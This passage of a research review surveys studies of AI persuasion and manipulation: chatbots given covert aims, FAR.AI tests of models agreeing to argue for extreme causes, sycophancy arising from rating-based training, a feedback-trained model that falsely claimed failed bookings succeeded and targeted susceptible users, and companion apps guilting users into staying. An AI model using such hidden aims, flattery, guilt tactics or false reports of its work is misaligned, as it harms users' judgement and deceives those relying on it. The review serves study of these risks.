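People who started on the side opposite the promoted one "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who started on the promoted side, or exactly at the midpoint, "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the promoted end. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

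| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Flipped, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Flipped, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened, policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Strengthened, health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Gave or staked money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Gave or staked money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
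| Gave or staked money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had by far its largest effect in finance. There, the odds of flipping (the number of people who flipped divided by the number who didn't) were 3.44 times as high after talking to the model with cues as after reading the cards. The odds ratio was 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health. Conversation also made people more willing to sign policy petitions and to stake money on their investments, but the differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance.

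In health, the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. This may be due as much to the cards as to the model. The health cards looked like reviews by earlier users, which people may find more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards. Participants also rated the model's knowledge lower in health than in policy, at 2.8 compared with 4.3 on a five-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

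Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and their money in policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their views. But these comparisons combine the people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they may show only that people in some countries sign petitions more readily, whether or not they have talked to a model.

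### Whether manipulative cues added to the effect

Telling Gemini to use manipulative cues changed its replies far more than it changed people's minds. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the model had this instruction, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others. Yet the two versions produced nearly the same results in these experiments, and none of the differences in results was statistically significant.

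This doesn't rule out a modest effect. In one group 49% of people flipped, compared with 46% in the other, and a rough calculation from the counts suggests the true gap could be anywhere from nearly ten points in the same direction to about two points in the opposite direction. Information seems to be the main thing that persuades people in these conversations, so the cues might also have helped a little while taking up space that could have gone to facts.

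Outside policy, the instruction sometimes made a difference. More investors strengthened their views (49% against 42%), and more people in the health experiments flipped (55% against 41%). The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how much emotional pressure the model applied in the other two subjects, or whether it caused these differences. In health, participants also rated the version with cues as more knowledgeable (3.3 against 2.8) and more helpful. The instruction apparently made the model livelier in conversation, which may be enough to explain the differences.

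Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to do so in conversations where the model maligned some group or cast doubt on institutions such as the news media.

These correlations are weak evidence about what the cues do. The researchers did not correct them for multiple testing. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, though the researchers probably tested fewer because they left out the rarest cues. With 32, one or two would look significant by chance alone. The researchers also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

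Even a strong correlation between a cue and persuasion could arise because the user's reactions affect which cues the model uses. For example, a participant might reject every ordinary argument for facial recognition, so the model asks how he would feel if a missing child were never found, and he still isn't convinced. Appeals to guilt would then correlate with failure because the model uses them on stubborn people, even if the appeals are slightly persuasive. Similarly, a model may start blaming an out-group only after the user has begun to agree. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign cues to conversations.

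The counts are also uncertain because another language model made them. This automated judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by professors who study manipulation and persuasion, but it matched the human labels on borderline replies only 57% of the time. The human labels were also a weak standard, since experts agreed only slightly with the judge (0.15) and not at all with lay people (−0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact rates depend on where one draws the line, which even specialists can't agree on.

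### Hidden aims compared with honest advice

No participant in the DeepMind experiments talked to an honest model, so the experiments do not show that a manipulative model changes people's minds more than an honest one would. The cards used for comparison were also one-sided. Participants whose cards supported facial recognition saw six arguments for it and none against. In finance, three cards praised the promoted fund and three criticised its rival. The experiments therefore compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. A balanced adviser might have changed just as many minds, in whatever direction the evidence pointed.

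*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study that does include an honest adviser. The researchers gave each of 233 people three imaginary situations, either purchases (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional troubles (such as a quarrel with a friend). Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a likely scam, an expensive product with needless features, and a cheap one that required a costly subscription. For emotional troubles, they were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

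Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers instructed the neutral version to act in the user's interest. They gave the second version a hidden aim through a scoring system, which awarded 100 points for getting the user to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third version had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Like the reward model in the *Science* experiments, the scoring fits Klenk's description of indifference.

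In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the version with a hidden aim, and in 12.8% after talking to the neutral one. In the purchases, the rate was about 60% for the version with a hidden aim. The paper gives the neutral version's rate for purchases as 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract, but the gap is large either way. The neutral version also led people to switch to the best option in around 30% of cases in both kinds of situation, compared with about 5% of purchases and 12% of emotional situations for the version with a hidden aim.

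So a hidden aim can make advice much worse than honest advice from the same model. The size of the effect in ordinary life is unclear, because participants were choosing unbranded products for an imaginary customer and had no money at stake. The study also had no group that decided alone, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the absence of good advice.

The psychological tactics made almost no difference to people's choices. With them, the rates of harmful switching were 59.6% for purchases and 41.5% for emotional troubles. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to manipulate people, so manipulators need little expertise. This fits the DeepMind results but goes further than the comparison allows. Even without the list of tactics, the AI had instructions to reason about the user's emotions and the weaknesses associated with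 their personality, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of a hidden objective. Each group also had only about 39 people, too few to detect a modest difference.

The experiment also barely tested guilt or fear, because the version with tactics mostly tried to make people feel good. It used what the researchers call "pleasure induction" in 45.8% of its replies about emotional troubles and 29.8% of those about purchases, while guilt trips appeared in 5.1% and 2.4%. In the purchase conversations, 28.9% of participants who got the version with tactics spontaneously mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the hidden aim alone and nobody for the neutral version. The tactics raised suspicion and brought few if any extra sales, though most people still called all three versions helpful.

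### Harmful and prosocial aims

An operator can also hide a benevolent aim, such as having a chatbot encourage users to see their friends more often or think twice before sharing personal data. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful and prosocial aims in PUPPET, a study of 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial.

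When the model had a hidden aim, participants' beliefs moved 5.8 points toward it on average, compared with 1.4 points when the model had no hidden aim. Nearly all the movement came from harmful aims, which shifted beliefs by about 10 points, while prosocial aims shifted them by roughly zero. Giving the model a profile of the participant made no detectable difference.

Bad advice isn't necessarily more persuasive than good advice. Shen and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which people who already believe what a prosocial chatbot tells them have little room to change. For example, somebody who already distrusts companies with her data won't change much after hearing that she should be careful. When people did have room to improve, as in the purchases that Sabour and colleagues set up, a helpful model swayed many of them. "Harmful" also describes the chatbot's aim, not necessarily the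 belief it promotes. One of the statements was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and a person could come to agree with that without being harmed or even mistaken.

The PUPPET study can't separate the effect of hidden aims from that of manipulative tactics, because the models with hidden aims were also told to use those tactics. Its successor, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence about concealment. People's beliefs shifted 78% less when the chat window pointed out the model's tactics and hidden incentive as they talked.

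Shen and colleagues also tested whether propensity predicts efficacy. They applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or measuring persuasion to their transcripts, and none of the scores correlated well with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict a participant's final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change was at best 0.46, so the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Some of that success may have come from the fact that the models were given each person's starting rating, which limits how far the rating can move, since someone who starts at 95 can't rise by 20.

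The change also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The median was close to zero, so the averages depend heavily on a minority who changed a lot. Current methods are not very good at identifying those people from the transcript.

### Emotional appeals without a hidden aim

Because researchers wrote all of these aims into the prompts, the experiments don't show how models behave when people simply ask them for help. Some evidence on that comes from conversations that Akbulut and colleagues simulated, with a second language model playing the participant. When Gemini was told only to help the participant reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue. The rate was 22.3% with a covert goal and 64.5% with an instruction to use the cues. In these simulations, then, a goal alone made cues about twelve times as common, without any instruction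 to use them. The simulated rates are well above those with real people, so the ratios between them matter more than the rates themselves.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied a wider range of techniques across five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They turned popular posts from four Reddit forums into questions and simulated thousands of conversations without instructing the models to persuade anyone. At least one persuasive technique appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 replies.

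That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of 40 techniques includes logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of replies and is hard to avoid when answering a question well. The emotional techniques were mostly kind. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall, and affirmation and compliments were also more common. Alibaba's Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals more than the other models, while Claude relied more on logic and evidence.

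For comparison, the researchers collected 372 of the most popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Only 63.4% contained any of the techniques, but the human replies used negative emotion about 10 percentage points more often than the models did, and only the humans made threats. The comparison is a bit unfair to the humans because a Reddit comment can be a one-line joke, while a chatbot's answer is usually several paragraphs long and has more room for the techniques.

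When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the models mostly did more of what they had been doing. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies, and selective framing rose by 18 points. Invitations to reflect fell by about as much, to 3.7%. This pattern is closer to the example of the two funds than to an outburst of guilt or fear. A model told to sell something may sound as reasonable as before but stop asking the customer what she thinks.

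Neither set of simulations involved real people. The language models playing users may complain, agree or despair differently from real users, and so draw different replies. The results also come from single questions to general-purpose assistants, so they are weak evidence about companion chatbots whose operators profit from long sessions.

### Whether models agree to argue for harmful causes

Since hidden aims usually come from an operator, a model could protect users by refusing them. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro evidently accepted mild aims in these experiments. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also accept extreme ones. Their organisation, FAR.AI, has a standard test in which researchers prompt a model to persuade a user of a statement and count how often it tries. The statements range from cake being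 better than pie to support for terrorism and child abuse. The researchers used the models as released, without trying to bypass their safeguards.

Leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a serious crime, but in August 2025 FAR.AI found that many of them would try to persuade someone else to commit one. Even the most cautious of the leading models FAR.AI highlighted did so in about a quarter of cases. By February 2026, compliance on the plainly harmful topics had fallen to near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, however, complied with almost every request, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

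The Gemini result depended on the settings. One sentence in the original prompt described the task as a research study, and another told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. The researchers removed both at once, so the test can't show which one mattered. When the model had more time to reason before answering, its compliance fell from about 90% to about 25%. Compliance had also risen and fallen across earlier Gemini releases without a clear trend, which suggests that nobody was steadily training the models to refuse this kind of request.

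The near-zero figures for GPT and Claude show that developers can get models to refuse extreme aims. But the same two models refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and arguments for undermining human control of AI. An instruction to favour a fund with higher fees is milder still and looks like something a legitimate business might ask for, so there is much less reason to expect a model to refuse it.

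Kowal and colleagues measured attempts at persuasion rather than their success, because it would be unethical to try to convert real people to terrorism. They also question how Google interpreted its own tests of Gemini 3 Pro on milder subjects. Google reported that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier versions, but found no evidence that it was better at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of a participant changing sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the margins of error were so wide that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. They think the newer model is probably more persuasive. Later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues had far more participants but tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so they don't show whether it is more effective than the version before it.

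## Flattery, attachment and dependence

A chatbot can learn to flatter its users without being instructed to, unlike one that steers savers towards a riskier fund because somebody put that aim in its system prompt. Developers can set out to make a chatbot helpful, train it on the replies that people rate highly, and end up with one that mostly agrees with its users. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. This can influence people over weeks, because they return to an adviser that makes them feel good, and some become attached to it.

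Experiments show fairly clearly that people prefer advice that takes their side to advice that criticises them, and that being agreed with makes them surer they were right. When users say goodbye, some companion apps try to make them feel guilty or hint at something tempting, which keeps them chatting for another minute or so. The claim that chatbots make people dependent or addicted rests on much weaker studies.

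### How ratings turn into flattery

Suppose a man leaves his mother's birthday party early, so his sister has to clean up alone, and he asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong. The chatbot could reply that he had a hard week and was right to look after himself, or that his sister spent three hours on the dishes and he probably owes her an apology. Assume the second reply is the accurate one.

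Training starts with ratings. Suppose 65 out of 100 raters prefer the flattering reply. They could do so without being careless or vain, because they have heard only the man's side of the story and the flattering reply is kinder.

The reward model then learns to predict these choices. Under the standard formula, it predicts a 65% preference when the flattering reply scores about 0.62 points higher than the accurate one (the natural logarithm of 65/35). The score does not record why the raters chose as they did. If they also prefer flattering replies in thousands of other comparisons, the reward model will probably learn to give higher scores to replies that take the user's side, even in conversations no rater has seen.

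Finally, the developers train the chatbot to favour high-scoring replies. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to write nonsense that scores well. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of the flattering reply against the accurate one by e^(d/β), where d is the gap between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot flattered the man 20% of the time before this step, it would then do so 32% of the time with β at 1 and 85% of the time with β at 0.2.

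That second figure is well above the 65% of raters who preferred flattery. When the penalty is weak, training moves nearly all replies to whichever one scores higher, rather than dividing them in proportion to the votes. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the chatbot, even though nobody in the example wanted the man to misjudge his quarrel with his sister.

Ratings should do less damage where people can check the answer. Somebody who misses a train because a chatbot gave the wrong departure time will not rate it highly, but a man who asks whether he was to blame for an argument has no similar way to check what he is told.

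### Training on users' own feedback

The raters in the example judged a stranger's conversation. Companies can also train models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give in their own conversations, which cost nothing to collect. This changes what the model can learn, because users reveal a good deal about themselves as they type, while the model has no information about which paid rater will judge a reply.

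*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models, rather than real people, played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers repeatedly adjusted the model towards replies that earned approval. The method learns directly from the ratings, without a separate reward model, but the incentive to win approval is the same.

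Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users described a strong urge to take drugs or steal, the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model's flight-booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues then changed most of the users in the therapy-style conversations so that they rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users still approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while giving the other 98% good advice.

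An invented example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that most users give a thumbs-up to honest advice 80% of the time and to harmful encouragement 30% of the time, while the susceptible 2% give one to honest advice 20% of the time and to harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A chatbot that is always honest gets a thumbs-up in 78.8% of conversations, and one that always encourages gets one in 31.2%. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users and is honest with everyone else gets one in 80.2%. The developer sees satisfaction 1.4 points higher than with the always honest chatbot, and almost every conversation she samples contains honest advice.

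The usual safeguards did not reliably work. Filling up to three quarters of the training data with standard safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the first model from lying about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no problems in the model that targeted 2% of users, probably because those tests included few people like its targets.

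The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied, and the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so this is poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

These results show what feedback training can do in a simulation with small models. The descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, although the result held when the researchers left out those hints. Williams and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how much sycophancy comes from ratings and how much comes from the text models first learn from.

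Other evidence supports parts of the 2024 result. In a study with real people at about the same time, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on ratings can teach it to convince its raters that wrong answers are right. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a public backlash over its sycophancy, so flattery can get past a large company's checks. Neither case involved a chatbot that treated susceptible people differently from everyone else. That behavior is the most worrying part of the 2024 result and still the least tested.

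### What flattering advice does to people

The simulated users rewarded flattery because the researchers told them to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real people also reward flattery, and how it affects their judgement.

They first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others take the user's side. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged the writer to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

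The models sided with the writer about half the time, as random guessing would. Because every post had the same verdict, this test alone can't distinguish an indulgent model from one with poor judgement. But other results point to indulgence. On general requests for advice, human advisers who took a clear position endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models endorsed them far more often. When they took a clear position, the models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

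The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels where Reddit had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. On a seven-point scale, those who read the flattering reply rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

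In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The flattered group felt 1.04 points more in the right and was 0.49 points less willing to make repairs. The smaller effects make sense, since people know far more about their own quarrels and had presumably made up their minds long before.

People rated the flattering advice 9–15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to the adviser with similar questions. Their trust in the AI model was also 6–9% higher where the researchers compared it. These differences are modest, but the 65% majority in the birthday party example was modest too.

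According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instructed one chatbot in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". These experiments therefore don't compare flattery with honesty. Some participants must have been mostly in the right. They had good reason to distrust a chatbot that insisted they were wrong, and no reason to apologise because of what it said.

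Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than flattery making them more sure. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The flattering chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

A friendly manner made no detectable difference to participants' judgements, and neither did labelling the advice as AI-written, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. The content of the replies is a more likely cause of flattery's effect. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Participants nevertheless often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and advice had a stronger effect on those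 who considered the adviser objective.

These results also suggest that the problem extends beyond the small minority who, in Williams and colleagues' account, reward bad advice. Personality and demographics made little difference to the effect of flattery. If almost anyone responds to it, a chatbot can win approval by flattering everybody, without having to identify the gullible.

If the man with the angry sister ends up more confident than the facts warrant, the flattery counts as manipulation under the factual version of the faulty-state definition, even though nobody intended it.

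### Pleas and hints when users say goodbye

Flattery makes people more willing to return. Some companion apps also make it harder to leave, as the invented chatbot did when it told a woman going to bed that it had waited for her all day. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how common such replies are and whether they work.

The abstract describes a sample of 1,200 "real farewells", but they came from conversations on real apps in which GPT-4o played the user. In each one, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a chatbot, and the researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers classified the replies by hand.

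On the five main commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The researchers found no manipulative replies on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%) or pressed the user to answer a question (20%). In 13%, the chatbot wrote as if it were holding the user back or as if the user needed its permission to leave.

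These rates don't measure how often real users receive such messages. In three collections of real conversations, only about 12–23% contained a goodbye, although goodbyes were more common in long conversations. The rates also don't show that companies designed the pleas. On Character.ai, for instance, users create the characters, and some presumably want a character who acts like a jealous boyfriend. Flourish produced no pleas, which suggests that a company can avoid them.

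To test the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five messages based on the audit. Participants could end the conversation at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

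| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

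All five messages kept people longer than the polite farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", must refer to the number of messages people sent, since the time they stayed rose about sixfold. The multiple is so large because people who received a polite farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective message kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

The polite farewell also closed the conversation, while the other messages invited an answer. A friendly question about the user's plans for the evening might also have kept people talking, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from emotional pressure. This problem is greatest for the hint of "one more thing", which almost anyone will ask about. In a sample of conversations that continued after the hint, every participant showed curiosity.

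According to their questionnaire answers, neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained only a little of the hint's effect, six or seven extra seconds in a follow-up experiment. Anger helped explain the extra messages, some of which were complaints. Many people were just being polite. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after eight in the evening. In the sample of 250 continued conversations, 43% contained a polite reply, and in 75% the participant repeated that they wanted to go.

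But these participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. Guilt might matter much more to someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but they didn't test guilt in that experiment, and ten more minutes is too little time to build a relationship.

People resented some tactics much more than others. The plea and the grab made them want to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint had neither effect, and it held people longest, so a company that cared only about engagement would have good reason to prefer it. Karpas (2026) suggests in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that guilt and coercion work less well because people notice them and become wary. That can't be the full explanation, because participants also rated the hint as more manipulative than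 a neutral farewell, so they apparently noticed it but didn't much mind.

### Loneliness, attachment and addiction

People can become attached to a machine without believing that it has feelings. Karpas gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive. Companion chatbots give people many more reasons to feel needed. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), emotional dependence on Replika often involves seeing the chatbot as having needs that the user must meet.

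An attachment like this can be good for people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier study led by De Freitas, participants talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell after each session, by more than they had expected. On most days, they were also less lonely after the session than a control group.

The control group became less lonely over the week too, so a before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the benefit. The analysis also covered only people who completed all seven days, which may have excluded some who got little from the conversations. The study is good evidence that the conversations relieve loneliness on the same day, but a week is too short to show whether people start to rely on them.

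*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial that OpenAI and MIT designed to look for harm as well as relief. The trial measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. It compared a text chatbot with two voice chatbots, one neutral and one engaging, and personal conversations with impersonal and open-ended ones. These comparisons can show which kind of chatbot or conversation is worse for people, but not whether the participants would have been better off with no chatbot, because every group had one.

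Cause and effect are hard to separate in surveys done outside the laboratory. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, and heavy use may leave less time for friends. Either could produce a correlation in a single survey.

Dependence is also hard to define. Three people might each spend two hours a day with a chatbot. A programmer uses it to write code. A retired teacher enjoys talking to it about novels and then goes out to see friends. A student can't calm down without it and has stopped answering friends' calls. All three might say they would feel uneasy if they lost access, but only the student is in obvious trouble.

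Many questionnaires would not reliably tell these people apart. The same scoping review found that researchers often adapt scales for internet or smartphone addiction, or write their own. Some of the new scales have questions about craving and withdrawal that may confuse needing a tool with needing a companion. Others measure how attached people feel but not how dependent they are. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* similarly notes that the same amount of time spent using AI can be casual enjoyment for one person and a way of coping with distress for another.

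Recent reviews are therefore cautious. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 studies with original data on reliance, attachment and related problems, and rated the evidence from 16 of them weak and from the other six moderate. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete search records, so another reviewer might have found different studies or graded them differently. But *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when AI companions change or disappear, also concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on them as a clinical disorder.

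Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction object that few studies show people suffering serious consequences or struggling to function. That is a good reason not to diagnose the retired teacher, but a weaker reason to dismiss the student's case, since cases like his may be too rare for a general survey to detect. A chatbot can also influence people who aren't addicted to it. If a man asks a flattering chatbot about his sister twice a week, its answers could damage his relationship with her, even if he would hardly notice losing the chatbot.

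For AI companions that people would notice losing, how users respond when the companion changes may be a better test of dependence. Some Replika users reacted with something like grief when the company removed erotic roleplay. Grief alone doesn't prove dependence, because people also grieve for friends and pets. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, proposes looking for people who repeatedly fail to adapt to such a change and whose distress persists or interferes with daily life. It presents this as a hypothesis, and researchers would still have to show that it predicts harm better than asking people how attached they are.

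## Whether AI influence can become psychological control

Psychological control means steadily and reliably directing what a person believes and does, in a way that the person can't easily notice or escape. Many people depend on a chatbot, as they depend on their phones, without being controlled by it. The evidence so far doesn't show an AI system controlling anyone in this sense. In the worst cases, people have held bizarre beliefs for weeks while a chatbot agreed with them, but even then it is hard to find an aim that the chatbot was steering them towards.

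### What control requires

Researchers who study domestic abuse have described in detail how one person controls another. In *Coercive Control* (2007), the sociologist Evan Stark argued that counting assaults misses much of the harm, because an abuser who rarely hits his partner may still decide whom she sees, what she spends and when she leaves the house. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour in close relationships a crime in 2015. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim.

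Civil courts have long dealt with a related problem under the doctrine of undue influence, which lets them cancel a gift or contract that somebody obtained by abusing another person's trust. If an old man signs his house over to the carer he relies on for everything, an English court may presume undue influence. To rebut the presumption, the carer will usually try to show that the man had independent advice.

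These ideas suggest five conditions for psychological control:

- reliability: the influence usually works on this particular person, and not just on average across many people;
- persistence: it lasts between encounters;
- direction: it moves the person towards an aim that somebody or something else has set;
- isolation: it keeps away people and information that could correct the person;
- difficulty of leaving: the person would lose a great deal by leaving, or can't see that there is anything to leave.

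Psychological control is hard to achieve, and even organisations with a reputation for it often fail. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who had attended workshops run by the Unification Church, which critics accused of brainwashing. About nine in ten of them didn't join the church.

### One voter and ten million voters

Persuasion experiments offer little evidence that AI influence works reliably. In the DISARM experiment, Smith and colleagues had a chatbot steer people towards a harmful conclusion, for example that they should put their money into high-risk investments. Participants who received no warning moved an average of 15.3 points towards the conclusion on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a large effect, but the standard deviation was 25 points. If the changes followed a normal curve, about 27% of these participants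 either didn't move or moved away from the conclusion.

A much smaller shift could still decide a vote. Suppose that a country holds a referendum, and that:

- 10 million voters each have one conversation with a chatbot that argues for Yes;
- their opinions beforehand follow a normal curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25;
- everyone above 50 votes Yes and everyone below 50 votes No;
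- the conversation moves every voter up by exactly 3 points, the shift lasts until polling day, and nobody argues for No.

Only the people who started between 47 and 50 change their votes. They are about 4.8% of voters, or 478,000 people, and their switch turns what would have been a tied referendum into a Yes win by about 956,000 votes. Whoever runs the chatbot has decided the result without controlling any individual voter, and more than 95% of voters vote as they would have anyway.

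The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the shift faded to about a seventh of its original size, as it did over several months in the longest follow-up of policy conversations, only about 70,000 people would change their votes. If the No campaign had an equally good chatbot, the effects of the two chatbots might roughly cancel out.

Direction is the easiest of the other conditions to meet, because an operator can write an aim into the system prompt. Persistence looks weak, at least after a single conversation. Experiments can hardly test isolation or difficulty of leaving, since participants barely know the chatbot and go back to their friends when the session ends. When users of companion apps said goodbye, messages urging them to stay kept them for only a minute or so. Researchers have looked for evidence on these conditions in the records of people who talked to chatbots for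 months.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families had reported it. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group had documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots led people to become very confident in outlandish beliefs.

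The Stanford-led team, which included a psychiatrist, wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. The team then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score every message against the codes. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's scores matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement varied widely between codes and was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

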